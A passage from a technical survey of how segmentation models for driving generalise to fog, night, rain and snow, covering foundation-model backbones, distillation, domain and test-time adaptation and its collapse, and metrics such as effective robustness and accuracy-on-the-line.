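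tqdm fine-tunes its whole image network and does as well as FADA, so the table does not show that a backbone must stay almost unchanged. However, tqdm takes a lot of computation to train. Zhang and Tan cite 20 hours on four 80 GB processors, compared with 15 hours on one 24 GB processor for MFuser. LASA's result suggests that added variation still helps when the backbone is smaller. The same frozen ResNet-50 averaged 44.6 without LASA's additional parts, about 10 points less than with them.

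### Training by day, testing in bad weather

To test models in bad weather, researchers train them on Cityscapes and evaluate them on ACDC. The scores below are mostly for ACDC's validation images. RobustNet and CMFormer are earlier methods that don't use a foundation model.

| Method | Backbone | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RobustNet | ResNet-50 | 64.3 | 24.3 | 56.0 | 49.8 |
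| CMFormer | Swin-L | 77.8 | 33.7 | 67.6 | 64.3 |
| Rein | DINOv2 | 79.5 | 55.9 | 72.5 | 70.6 |
| FADA | DINOv2 | 80.2 | 57.4 | 75.0 | 73.5 |
| Causal-Tune | DINOv2 | 81.3 | 56.2 | 75.2 | 75.4 |
| MFuser | DINOv2 and EVA02 | 82.3 | 57.9 | 78.6 | 74.9 |

Night is the worst condition for every method, but foundation models helped most there. Rein beat CMFormer by 22 points at night but only 2 in fog. Later light fine-tuning methods have added little at night. Causal-Tune gained almost 5 points over Rein in snow but only 0.3 at night.

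How much worse Rein does at night depends on which images are used. On ACDC's larger test set, Wei and colleagues report 76.4 for Rein in fog, 70.6 at night, 78.2 in rain and 79.5 in snow. Night is still the lowest, but it is 6 points below fog instead of 24 as on the validation set. The validation set has only about 100 images per condition, so a few badly labelled buses or trains can pull down the average over classes. The choice of images may also explain why Jangamreddy and colleagues reported 69.5 at night for an unadapted DINOv2 model, which looked too high beside Rein's 55.9.

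Mixing scores from the two sets distorts comparisons. Zhang and colleagues list a night score of 52.7 for HGFormer, another transformer method, which is only 3 points below Rein. But Wei and colleagues report the same 52.7 as a test-set score, and Rein is 18 points ahead on that set.

Bi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AdaDCP*, split a foundation model's features by frequency, as Causal-Tune does, but keep the components that vary with the weather and align them with those that do not. They report better results than earlier methods on eight datasets of adverse conditions.

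Training on synthetic images leaves a much larger gap at night. Trained on GTA5, LASA scored 51.3 in fog, 50.3 in snow and 43.3 in rain, but 23.7 at night. The night score was still almost 9 points higher than that of the best earlier ResNet-50 method in Zhu and colleagues' comparison.

### Whether the test domains were unseen

Pretraining may already have covered the test domains, since web images very likely include streets at night and in snow. Maxime Oquab and colleagues gathered part of DINOv2's pretraining images by searching for web pictures that resembled existing datasets, including the Cityscapes training set. When a DINOv2 model trained on GTA5 is tested on Cityscapes, its backbone has therefore already learned from many similar images, although without labels.

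Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) tested how much such overlap matters for CLIP by filtering LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (Son, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that when CLIP learned only from natural photographs, without drawings and other renditions, its performance in unfamiliar domains fell to about that of models trained on ImageNet alone. Much of its apparent ability to generalise from photographs to sketches had come from sketches in its training data.

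Piotr Teterwak and colleagues found in the same year that having similar images in the pretraining data is not enough for good performance. They proposed that a fine-tuned model does well on a test image if pretraining had already aligned the image with its class name, meaning that their vectors were close. They split the DomainBed test images by alignment. Recent methods did very well on the aligned images, but every method they tested struggled on the rest. A higher overall score may therefore reflect better pretraining rather than better generalisation.

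Son and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and measured the change in accuracy on 33 other datasets, each scored for its distance from ImageNet. Fine-tuning helped less on more distant datasets (a correlation of −0.76), and on the most distant ones, all the methods that fine-tuned the whole network did worse than the original CLIP. However, the distance score combines images and class names, and the correlation was −0.61 for the names alone and only −0.10 for the images alone. The result therefore seems to reflect unfamiliar classes more than unfamiliar visual conditions such as weather.

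They also tried to make CLIP forget some domains. While continuing its normal training on 595,000 captioned images, they adjusted its image network until a small classifier could no longer tell DomainNet pictures from random noise. Accuracy on DomainNet's clip art fell from 64.3% to 53.0%, and average accuracy on the 33 datasets fell from 51.1% to 45.5%. Training on the captioned images without the forgetting step gave an average of 49.7%, so that step caused most of the drop in average accuracy.

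Son and colleagues then fine-tuned this altered CLIP on ImageNet. MIRO and Wise-FT, two methods that keep a network close to its pretrained state, raised accuracy on ImageNet from 48.8% to 74.1% and 72.9% respectively. On ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, they lowered it from 52.7% to 33.2% and 43.0%. Staying close to the pretrained model seems to give little protection on kinds of images that model has learned little about. But the forgetting step also reduced accuracy on DomainNet's ordinary photographs by 7 points, so it may have damaged the network more generally.

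None of these three studies removed night or snow images from a backbone's pretraining data and then tested the backbone on street scenes, so it is unclear how much of Rein's score of 70.6 at night comes from night images in DINOv2's data and how much from features that would have worked at night without them.

A developer can reasonably choose a backbone for its broad coverage, since a model needs that coverage in use, much as Schwonberg and Gottschalk accepted borrowed photographs. Broad coverage is a less convincing reason to trust the model in conditions nobody has tested. If high scores come from coverage, they apply only to conditions that the pretraining data covered, and the developer often cannot find out which conditions those were. OpenAI, for example, has not published CLIP's training images.

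Rare conditions are the main difficulty, because they are probably rare on the web too. *Rein++* notes that rain, fog, night and snow are underrepresented in pretraining data. Rein scored lower in Singapore's violent rain than in ACDC's rain, which is consistent with this concern, though the city and camera also differed.

### Models small enough for a vehicle

A backbone of 300 million parameters may be too slow for a car's computer, which has to process images from several cameras many times a second. Developers can shrink a model by distillation, in which a small student network learns to reproduce the outputs or features of a large teacher. Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Knowledge Distillation from Vision Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, found that the usual procedure, which trains the student on the teacher's features and the source labels at the same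 time, loses much of the teacher's ability to generalise. They argue that the labels lead the student to learn rules that suit only the source domain.

Their method, GKD, separates the two:

1. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's features on ImageNet pictures, without labels.
2. It does the same on the source images, still without labels.
3. The algorithm freezes the student's backbone and trains a decoder on the source labels.

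The first two stages compare each patch of the student's image with all the teacher's patches, so the student also learns how the parts of an image relate. The table shows the results for students pretrained on ImageNet. The GTA5 column gives the usual average, and the other columns are for models trained on Cityscapes and tested on ACDC.

| Model | Parameters | GTA5 | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
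| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher, DINOv2-L | 325 million | 61.1 | 78.9 | 54.6 | 72.6 | 69.4 |
| Student, usual distillation | 107 million | 49.9 | 71.3 | 33.2 | 57.0 | 55.7 |
| Student, GKD | 107 million | 57.9 | 76.7 | 43.8 | 68.4 | 69.4 |
| Teacher, DINOv2-B | 107 million | 58.8 | 77.5 | 49.9 | 69.9 | 67.6 |
| Student, usual distillation | 42 million | 46.4 | 63.6 | 31.4 | 50.1 | 51.3 |
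| Student, GKD | 42 million | 54.1 | 72.7 | 39.3 | 58.4 | 60.4 |

The 107-million-parameter student matched its teacher in snow and came close in fog, but lost 11 points at night. The 42-million-parameter student lost 11 points at night and 12 in rain. Compression reduces performance most in conditions where the teacher is already weak, which averages over all conditions would not show.

Most of the improvement comes from training the student on features before labels. For the smaller student, this raised the GTA5 average from 46.4 to 53.1 even with a simple loss. The more elaborate comparison of patches added 1 point. Freezing the backbone in the last stage added only 0.1, so training on the source labels did little harm to the good features the student had already learned.

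Distillation also reduces the need for labels. The smaller student scored 51.4 after GKD with a sixteenth of the GTA5 labels, while the same network scored 37.2 when trained on all the labels without a teacher. Lv and colleagues measured accuracy and size, but not speed on the kind of computer a car would carry.

### Classes without training labels

The models compared so far can assign only the 19 Cityscapes classes. Zhao and colleagues built their open-vocabulary driving benchmark to test new classes and new domains together. Models in this benchmark train on Cityscapes or GTA5 with only seven classes (road, pavement, building, vegetation, sky, person and car). One part of the test uses the usual 19 classes on ACDC, BDD100K and Mapillary Vistas, and another uses up to 58 classes, including tunnels, traffic cones and police vehicles.

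In unfamiliar conditions, a patch's similarity to a class name can be misleading. For example, a patch in the wrong part of the image can have a high similarity to "sky". Zhao and colleagues argue that CAT-Seg, a leading earlier model, spreads these errors because it refines each patch's similarities by attending to neighbouring patches.

The S²-Corr method reads the patches in sequence and keeps a running summary in which the weight of earlier patches shrinks at each step. If each step keeps 80% of the weight, an error from ten patches back retains about 11% of its original weight. The network learns to adjust this rate, so it can reduce the weight faster where the similarities seem unreliable.

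With a large EVA02 backbone trained on the seven Cityscapes classes, S²-Corr averaged 55.8 on the 19-class sets and 53.2 on the larger vocabulary, compared with 49.3 and 50.0 for CAT-Seg. With 58 classes, a smaller version processed 22 images a second, about twice as many as CAT-Seg.

Training on scenes like those in the test seems to matter more than training on many classes. CAT-Seg scored about 32 on the 19-class sets after training on COCO-Stuff, which has 118,000 everyday images and 171 classes, including 17 that also occur in the test. It scored about 17 points higher after training on 3,000 street images with only seven classes.

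Some of the results for new classes may be too optimistic. Zhao and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to add animals, furniture and other obstacles to ACDC and BDD100K images. S²-Corr scored 62.0 on the altered ACDC images, which have 41 classes, but 54.3 on the original ones, which have 19. The added objects may be unusually easy to recognise because Stable Diffusion generated them to match their names. On real photographs of roadworks, where the classes include workers, cones and barriers, S²-Corr scored 41.9.

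## Adapting a model to new conditions after training

A carmaker that plans to sell in a snowier country can record street images there, even if it cannot afford to label them all. Domain adaptation can use these images to adjust the model before release, while test-time adaptation adjusts it once the car is on the road.

### Training on guessed labels

Most recent adaptation methods for segmentation rely on self-training, in which predictions on target images serve as labels. A network that trains directly on its own answers mostly becomes surer of them, so these methods use a student and a teacher, as CLOUDS does. The teacher supplies the guessed labels, and its parameters θ′ follow the student's parameters θ as a moving average:

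θ′ ← αθ′ + (1 − α)θ.

With α = 0.999, the teacher moves a thousandth of the way towards the student at each step. After 1,000 steps, its starting parameters still have a weight of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Averaging smooths out the student's latest errors, so the teacher is usually more accurate.

Lukas Hoyer and colleagues published three widely used methods of this kind, DAFormer and HRDA in 2022 and MIC in 2023. A training step in DAFormer has four main parts:

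1. The student learns from a source image with its true labels.
2. The teacher assigns every pixel of a target image its most probable class.
3. The algorithm cuts half the classes out of a source image and pastes them onto the target image. The pasted pixels keep their true labels, and the others get the teacher's guesses.
4. The student learns from this mixed image, and the teacher then moves towards the student.

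To limit the damage from wrong guesses, DAFormer measures the share of the target image's pixels on which the teacher's top probability exceeds 0.968. It multiplies the loss on the guessed labels by this share. If the share is 60% for a rainy street and 20% for a dark one, guesses for the dark street count a third as much. This works only if the teacher's confidence is lower when its guesses are wrong. DAFormer also picks source images with rare classes more often, since a student trained on very few bicycles may stop predicting them, and the teacher would then stop too.

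HRDA combines a large low-resolution crop, which shows the surroundings, with a small high-resolution one, which shows details such as distant poles. MIC hides random squares of the target image and trains the student to match the teacher's labels for the complete image, so the student has to predict the labels of the hidden parts from their surroundings.

### From Cityscapes to ACDC

Wei and colleagues list scores on the ACDC test images for methods that train on labelled Cityscapes images and unlabelled ACDC images of fog, night, rain and snow. Their own method, Rein-A, is the adaptation part of Rein++.

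| Method | Year | mIoU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ADVENT | 2019 | 32.7 |
| DAFormer | 2022 | 55.4 |
| HRDA | 2022 | 68.0 |
| MIC | 2023 | 70.4 |
| CoDA | 2024 | 72.6 |
| Rein-A, large DINOv2 | 2025 | 77.7 |
| Rein-A, giant DINOv2 | 2025 | 78.4 |

DAFormer scored an IoU of only 58.4 on road and 51.3 on sky, two classes that are normally easy, while HRDA scored 88.3 and 85.9. DAFormer's teacher probably mislabelled large areas with enough confidence to pass the filter.

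Rein-A freezes the backbone and trains only Rein's small correction modules and the decoder. It uses DAFormer's mixed images and MIC's hidden squares, and adds a module that assigns classes to the regions outlined by SAM 2, a newer version of SAM. The student learns from these labels as well as from the teacher's. When Wei and colleagues adapted a GTA5 model to Cityscapes, the full method scored 76.9. The score was 71.8 without the SAM 2 module, and 71.5 when they fine-tuned the whole backbone instead of Rein's modules.

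It is less clear how much the unlabelled ACDC images contribute. With the same large DINOv2 backbone, Rein scored 77.6 on the ACDC test set without them, 0.1 points less than Rein-A. On the validation images the gain appears to be 5 points, from 71.9 to 76.9, but the second figure may come from a different experiment, because 76.9 is also Rein-A's score for adapting from GTA5 to Cityscapes. The gain from GTA5 to Cityscapes is better documented, at about 6 points. Unlabelled photographs may add less to a model trained on Cityscapes because it has already learned from real photographs.

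A larger backbone doesn't rule out confident errors either. On Dark Zurich's night images, Rein-A's IoU for sky was 92.5 with the large DINOv2 but 51.2 with the giant one, even though the giant one's average was slightly higher. A developer with no labelled night images could easily choose the giant one without noticing its errors on sky.

### What a few labels add

Even a few labelled target images can help a lot, as ten Waymo scenes did for the German car detector. In segmentation, Rein reached 82.5 on Cityscapes with fewer than 200 labelled images from that dataset, while Rein-A's best score there with unlabelled images was 78.2. The comparison is rough because Rein had also trained on three synthetic datasets, while Rein-A had used only one, GTA5.

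Labelling 200 images takes about 660 hours at ACDC's rate of 3.3 hours per image. A carmaker can do that for one condition, but perhaps not for every combination of weather and country. Some of the labelled images can also serve as a test set, which self-training alone doesn't provide.

### Batch normalisation after dark

Once a car is in use, the simplest repair concerns batch normalisation. For each feature x, it computes

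γ(x − μ)/σ + β,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation stored during training, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network has learned. Suppose that a brightness feature had a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 40 in the daytime training images. At night its mean is 40 and its standard deviation is 10. With γ = 1 and β = 0, three surfaces come out as follows.

| Surface | Value by day | Normalised by day | Value at night | Normalised with stored values | Normalised with recomputed values |
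| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dark | 80 | −1 | 30 | −2.25 | −1 |
| Average | 120 | 0 | 40 | −2 | 0 |
| Bright | 160 | 1 | 50 | −1.75 | 1 |

Many networks next set all negative values to zero. By day the bright surface still stands out, but at night the values for all three surfaces become zero, so the network loses the contrast that the camera recorded.

Steffen Schneider and colleagues proposed in 2020 to recompute the batch normalisation mean μ and standard deviation σ from the images that arrive in use, without changing any learned parameters. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) reports that this method raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on the most severe ImageNet-C corruptions from 18.0% to 31.5%.

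A mean taken from a few images is unreliable, so Schneider and colleagues also blended it with the stored one. If the stored mean μ_s counts as N images and the n new images have mean μ_t, the blended mean is

(Nμ_s + nμ_t)/(N + n).

With N = 16, one night image moves the mean in the example from 120 to 115, and 16 night images move it to 80. A small batch therefore corrects little of the mismatch.

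Batches that show mostly one class cause a different error. When a car waits behind a lorry, a feature that responds to lorries is high across most of every frame. This raises the feature's recomputed mean, so its normalised values for the lorry's pixels end up near zero, as if nothing unusual were there. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, note that methods based on normalisation generally need batches of at least 64 images, and that standard classification tests use large, well-mixed batches, often of 200. Successive frames from a car's camera are nearly identical, so even a large batch of them may contain little variety.

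### Entropy minimisation

TENT, which Dequan Wang and colleagues introduced in 2020, also changes some of the learned parameters. For each prediction, with probability y_c for class c, it computes the entropy

H = −Σ_c y_c log y_c.

TENT recomputes the normalisation statistics for each batch, then adjusts the scale and shift parameters, γ and β, by a gradient step that lowers the entropy of the model's predictions. Entropy is zero when one class has a probability of 1, and highest when all classes are equally likely. All other parameters stay fixed. The method relies on confident predictions being right more often than less confident ones.

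But the loss does not depend on the true class. If a night pixel has a 60% probability of being road and a 40% probability of being a person, its entropy is 0.67. Raising "road" to 90% lowers the entropy to 0.33, even if the pixel shows a person. Because every pixel shares the same γ and β, the update can also shift later predictions towards "road", and the next update starts from those shifted predictions. A network that gives every image the same label with complete confidence has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible.

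### Conditions that keep changing

Fog can lift, night can fall and rain can start during a single drive. Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, designed CoTTA for such sequences, in which nothing tells the model when one condition ends and another begins. It adjusts all the student's parameters, with three safeguards:

- A moving-average teacher supplies the labels.
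- If the original model is unsure about an image, the teacher's labels are an average over altered copies of it. For street scenes, the copies have seven sizes and include mirrored versions.
- After each update, the algorithm returns a randomly chosen 1% of the parameters to their original values. The chance that a given parameter escapes this for 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%.

Wang and colleagues tested CoTTA on SegFormer, a transformer trained on Cityscapes. They gave the model 400 ACDC images of each condition in turn (fog, night, rain and snow) and repeated the sequence ten times.

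| Method | Night, first round | Night, tenth round | Average over all rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 40.3 | 40.3 | 56.7 |
| Recomputed statistics | 38.0 | 38.0 | 52.0 |
| TENT | 40.2 | 29.8 | 52.3 |
| CoTTA | 41.2 | 41.0 | 58.6 |

The first two methods could correct little, because SegFormer has only one batch-normalisation layer. Its other normalisation layers compute their statistics from the current input, so they store no daytime values. The model also processed one image at a time, which makes recomputed statistics less reliable.

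TENT's performance also declines with DeepLabv3+ on a ResNet-101 backbone, which does use batch normalisation. In results listed by Jangamreddy and colleagues, TENT first raised the model's night score from 22.1 to 23.4, but the score had fallen to 14.4 by the tenth round.

### Collapse and resetting

Ten rounds of ACDC amount to only 16,000 images. Press and colleagues built a much longer test from ImageNet-C's corruptions, with 7.5 million images in each run. Every image has two corruptions, and one gradually weakens as the other strengthens from one image to the next. They balanced the two so that the images stay about equally hard for an unadapted network, which makes a fall in accuracy over time easier to attribute to the adaptation.

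The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy on the usual shorter test, which runs through the 15 corruptions one after another, and on the long test at medium difficulty.

| Method | Shorter test | Long test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Recomputed statistics | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| TENT | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 7.7% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| ETA's loss with regular resets | 46.5% | 38.9% |

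ETA lowers entropy only on images whose predictions are fairly confident and differ from the average of earlier predictions. It looked like one of the best methods on the shorter test, but ended up far worse than no adaptation on the long one. EATA adds a penalty for moving away from the original parameters, which prevented collapse in ResNet-50. But with a transformer backbone, EATA reached only 38.5% on the long test, compared with 42.0% for the unadapted model.

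Returning all parameters to their original values every 1,000 steps worked better than any of these methods, and reached 50.2% with the transformer. With 64 images per step, this resets the model every 64,000 images, or about every 36 minutes for a camera that takes 30 images a second. Recomputing the statistics also avoided collapse, because they start afresh with each batch and errors cannot build up.

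Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* that a moving-average teacher, which is meant to prevent collapse, only delays it. They adapted a network over 20 passes through the ImageNet-C sequence, using CoTTA's loss without its other safeguards. Average accuracy was 7.9% with the moving-average teacher and 31.3% with a teacher whose parameters never changed, compared with 18.0% for the unadapted network.

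The averaging formula explains the difference. With α = 0.999, the original parameters have a weight of 0.999ⁿ after n steps, which is less than 0.01% by step 10,000. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of past students, including their errors, which it passes on to the next student. Slower averaging postpones the problem. With α = 0.9999, the full CoTTA method did better than with a fixed teacher over 20 repetitions, but clearly worse over 100. A developer would therefore have to know in advance how long the model will keep adapting.

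### Recent results on streets

Newer methods have raised the scores on Wang and colleagues' ACDC sequence. Maharana and colleagues list a score of 62.2 for Hybrid-TTA (2025), with 45.5 at night, compared with 56.7 and 40.3 for the same SegFormer without adaptation. *Shared & Domain Self-Adaptive Experts with Frequency-Aware Discrimination for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports 61.9 over three rounds. *Instance-Aware Test-Time Segmentation for Continual Domain Shifts* (2025) sets a separate confidence threshold for each image and class, because a single threshold can accept almost every road pixel while rejecting most bicycle pixels.

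Adapting a model before release seems to improve it more than adapting it afterwards. HRDA, which uses the same kind of backbone as this SegFormer, gained about 8 points from training on unlabelled ACDC images, although that gain is the difference between a validation score and a test score.

SegBridge (Jangamreddy et al., CVPR 2026 Findings) adapts continually to new conditions while keeping DINOv2 frozen. It trains fewer than 2.3 million parameters, mostly prompts (extra input vectors for the decoder) and a small network that chooses among prompts for different conditions. It also keeps ten earlier examples, which is meant to reduce forgetting.

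They tested it on ACDC and three other datasets. SHIFT is a large synthetic driving set. IDD-AW has 5,000 images of Indian roads in rain, fog, snow and low light, and C-Driving is a set of BDD100K images in cloud, rain and snow. The first-round figures in the table are averages over four conditions.

| Dataset | No adaptation | SegBridge, first round | SegBridge, reported average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
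| ACDC | 70.7 | 72.3 | 77.9 |
| SHIFT | 64.2 | 66.1 | 68.4 |
| C-Driving | 61.3 | 66.6 | 68.8 |
| IDD-AW | 59.2 | Not given | 65.1 or 69.8 |

The ACDC average is 77.9, but the best of the four rounds with published scores averages 77.6. The supplement gives two different results for the full method on IDD-AW. The unadapted model scores the same in every round, so the rounds evidently repeat the same images. Later rounds therefore partly measure how well the model has adapted to those particular images. In the first round, which is closer to driving down a new road, the gain was about 2 points on ACDC and SHIFT and 5 on C-Driving.

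SegBridge adds 0.13 seconds per image, which Jangamreddy and colleagues consider fast enough for real-time use. But a car at 50 km/h travels 1.8 m in that time, and this delay alone would limit the system to about eight images a second.

All these tests are easier than real driving in some ways. Maharana and colleagues point out that the conditions come in a fixed order and the classes never change. In real driving, a change in weather can coincide with unfamiliar objects or a different camera.

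### Whether a model should change on the road

A test result applies to one set of parameters. After a few TENT updates, the model in the car is no longer the one its developer tested, and two cars that left the factory with identical software can soon label the same street differently. Without labels, nobody can measure whether the updates have helped. According to Maharana and colleagues, a model can lose the generalisation that its developers validated before deployment. To reproduce the model after an accident, investigators might need every image the car had processed since the model's last known state.

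Keeping a model fixed doesn't make it safe in conditions it wasn't tested in. HRNet scored high on Cityscapes but did badly on Swiss streets at night. But a fixed model always gives the same answer to the same image, so testers can look for its failures and restrict where it operates. An adapting model's failures also depend on the images it processed earlier.

One compromise is to limit how much the model can change. EATA penalises distance from the original parameters, and SegBridge trains less than 1% as many parameters as its backbone contains. But changing a few parameters can still change a model's behaviour drastically. TENT's accuracy fell to 1.4% even though it adjusts only scales and shifts. For safety, the limit would have to apply to the model's outputs. For example, a rule could prevent updates from making the model miss a pedestrian that the original model had detected, though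 this would also preserve the original model's false alarms.

Regular resets make the adaptation procedure easier to test. If every parameter returns to its original value every 1,000 steps, the model's state depends only on the images since the last reset. Developers can then replay many recorded drives of that length and measure the worst results. Without resets, errors may appear only on drives longer than any in the tests. However, a reset in the middle of a night drive brings back the daytime model, which has to adapt again. Maharana and colleagues instead describe updating only when the system detects a significant shift, which would leave the tested model in place in familiar conditions.

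The most cautious option is to adapt offline. Cars send unlabelled images to the developer, who trains a new version by self-training, tests it on labelled images from old and new conditions, and releases it as a fixed model, which is what approval procedures usually assess. With Rein-A and the large DINOv2, the trained parameters for each condition take up only 0.09 GB, so a car could carry separately tested sets for night, snow and fog, though it would still have to select the right one. The developer also needs labelled test images from each new condition, and the car's model can't adapt to an unfamiliar kind of fog until the next release.

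## Measuring performance across domains

A developer who has retrained a model for night and snow has a separate score for each condition, but usually needs a single number to decide whether the new version is better than the old one. There are several ways to combine the scores, and the choice can change which model ranks higher.

### Averages, worst domains and drops

In the table, Rₑ is the model's error rate in domain e, and wₑ is the share of its use that takes place there.

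| Number | Formula | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average over domains | mean of all Rₑ | How often is the model wrong if every tested condition counts equally? |
| Worst domain | largest Rₑ | How often is it wrong in the hardest tested condition? |
| Absolute drop | source accuracy − target accuracy | How many points does it lose in the new domain? |
| Relative drop | absolute drop / source accuracy | What share of its source accuracy does it lose? |
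| Weighted risk | Σₑ wₑRₑ | How often will it be wrong in use? |

On VLCS, the DomainBed dataset that combines four photograph collections, the best model depends on whether models are compared by average accuracy or by accuracy on their worst domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare their own ERM networks with the best earlier result, which Isabela Albuquerque and colleagues published in 2019. Each score is the accuracy on one collection after training on the other three.

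| Model | Caltech101 | LabelMe | SUN09 | VOC2007 | Average | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Albuquerque and colleagues | 95.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 71.1 | 75.9 | 67.6 |
| ERM | 97.6 | 63.3 | 72.2 | 76.4 | 77.4 | 63.3 |

ERM is 1.5 points better on average but 4.3 points worse in the worst domain, LabelMe. It leads by an average of 3.4 points on the other three collections, so it will make fewer errors overall unless more than about 44% of future images resemble LabelMe's.

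Weighted risk makes this calculation explicit, but it can hide dangerously poor performance in a rare condition. Suppose that 2% of a car's encounters with pedestrians happen in fog. Model A misses 1% of pedestrians in clear air and 10% in fog, so its weighted risk is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 10%, or 1.18%. Model B misses 0.5% in clear air and 20% in fog, for a weighted risk of 0.89%. B has the lower weighted risk even though it misses twice as many pedestrians in fog. The weights also need to be based on encounters rather than distance, since a car can drive many kilometres on a foggy motorway without meeting a pedestrian.

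A drop in score measures how much performance changes between domains, not how good it is in either. HRNet's score fell from 80.4 on Cityscapes to 35.3 on ACDC, an absolute drop of 45.1 points and a relative drop of 56%. A model that scored 5 on both datasets would show no drop, even though it performed poorly on both.

Mean corruption error (mCE), the standard score for the simulated corruptions of ImageNet-C, compares a model's errors with those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If E(s, c) is the model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, then

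CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c),

where the sums run over the five severities. The mCE is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions, times 100. Dividing by AlexNet's errors prevents the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. A second version, relative mCE, first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so it measures the loss caused by the corruption.

Corruption error and relative corruption error can rank networks differently. Suppose AlexNet's error rises from 43% on clean images to 82% in simulated fog, while a newer network's rises from 24% to 66%. The newer network's corruption error for fog is 66/82, or 80 on a scale where AlexNet scores 100. Its relative corruption error is (66 − 24)/(82 − 43), or 108. The newer network makes fewer mistakes in fog than AlexNet, but fog raises its error by 42 percentage points, compared with 39 for AlexNet.

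### Effective robustness

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to separate robustness from general accuracy. In its example, one model falls from 80% on the standard test set to 75% on a shifted one, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but it started 10 points higher and lost almost three times as much.

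Their measure first needs a baseline. They plot the standard and shifted accuracy of many ordinary models and fit a curve, β(x), which gives the shifted accuracy to expect from a model with standard accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is the amount by which it beats this expectation:

ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(standard accuracy of f).

Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on the shifted set minus the accuracy expected of ordinary models with the same standard accuracy. Suppose ordinary models with 80% standard accuracy reach 68% on the shifted set, and those with 90% reach 80%. A model with 80% standard accuracy that reaches 75% on the shifted set then has an effective robustness of +7 points, while one with 90% that reaches 76% has −4 points.

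A technique can raise effective robustness while making a model less accurate on both standard and shifted images, so Taori and colleagues also compute relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that the technique causes. The two measures gave opposite results for adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it. On a test of small changes between video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but ResNet-50 networks trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than a ResNet-50 trained without adversarial images.

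Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers, 86 of which used a technique meant to increase robustness. They compared robustness to simulated corruptions with robustness on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's own test set, and found a correlation of only 0.24. Several models resisted noise, blur and artificial weather much better than expected but gained little or nothing on the new photographs. Among the more accurate models, only those trained on much more data clearly beat the baseline, by about 2 points at most, and one network trained on 300 million images fell slightly below the baseline.

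This is good evidence against using an average over corruptions as a general measure of robustness, but weaker evidence about driving in bad weather. None of the natural test sets isolated fog, rain or darkness, so the study did not test whether resistance to simulated fog helps in real fog. There were also exceptions, such as a network trained with two kinds of heavy image alteration, which had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R's paintings and cartoons.

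In 2021 OpenAI reported that CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet's labels, closed up to 75% of the accuracy gap between ImageNet and several shifted test sets, so the earlier finding that large gains were out of reach is now out of date. However, CLIP's training images came from the web and may have included pictures much like those in the tests.

### Accuracy on the line

The baseline curve is useful only if ordinary models follow it closely. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models to find out when they do. The models ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers to transformers, with different settings, training times and amounts of data. On many shifts they fell close to a straight line:

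Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b.

Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 98% into about 2, so it spreads out accuracies close to 100%. With a = 1 and b = −0.5, a model with 84% source accuracy reaches 69% in the target domain, and one with 98% reaches 94%. The absolute drop is 15 points for the first model and about 4 for the second, although both lie on the line and neither has any effective robustness.

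R² measures how much of the variation in target accuracy the line explains, from 0 to 1.

| Shift | R² | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small photographs to the same photographs with simulated fog | 0.99 | 790 |
| Satellite images to later years, scored in the worst region | 0.98 | 162 |
| Camera traps to new locations, pretrained models | 0.88 | 66 |
| Camera traps to new locations, models trained from scratch | 0.54 | 63 |

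Where a line fits the relationship between source and target accuracy well, a developer can improve target accuracy by improving source accuracy, which needs no target data. More training data, longer training and different settings moved models along the line rather than above it.

Under some shifts, accuracy on the training domains has no linear relationship with accuracy on a new domain, so developers can't use it to predict which models will fail. In Camelyon17, for example, a network has to find tumours in tissue images from a hospital that was not in the training data. Among models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%.

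Scores on street scenes in bad weather may not follow a line either. In its original paper, RefineNet scored 73.6 on Cityscapes, well below HRNet's 80.4, but when both were trained on Cityscapes and tested on ACDC, RefineNet scored 43.7 and HRNet only 35.3. Two networks are too few to establish a trend, and the much higher ACDC scores of later models show that performance on clear streets and in bad weather can still improve together.

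### What a rising line can hide

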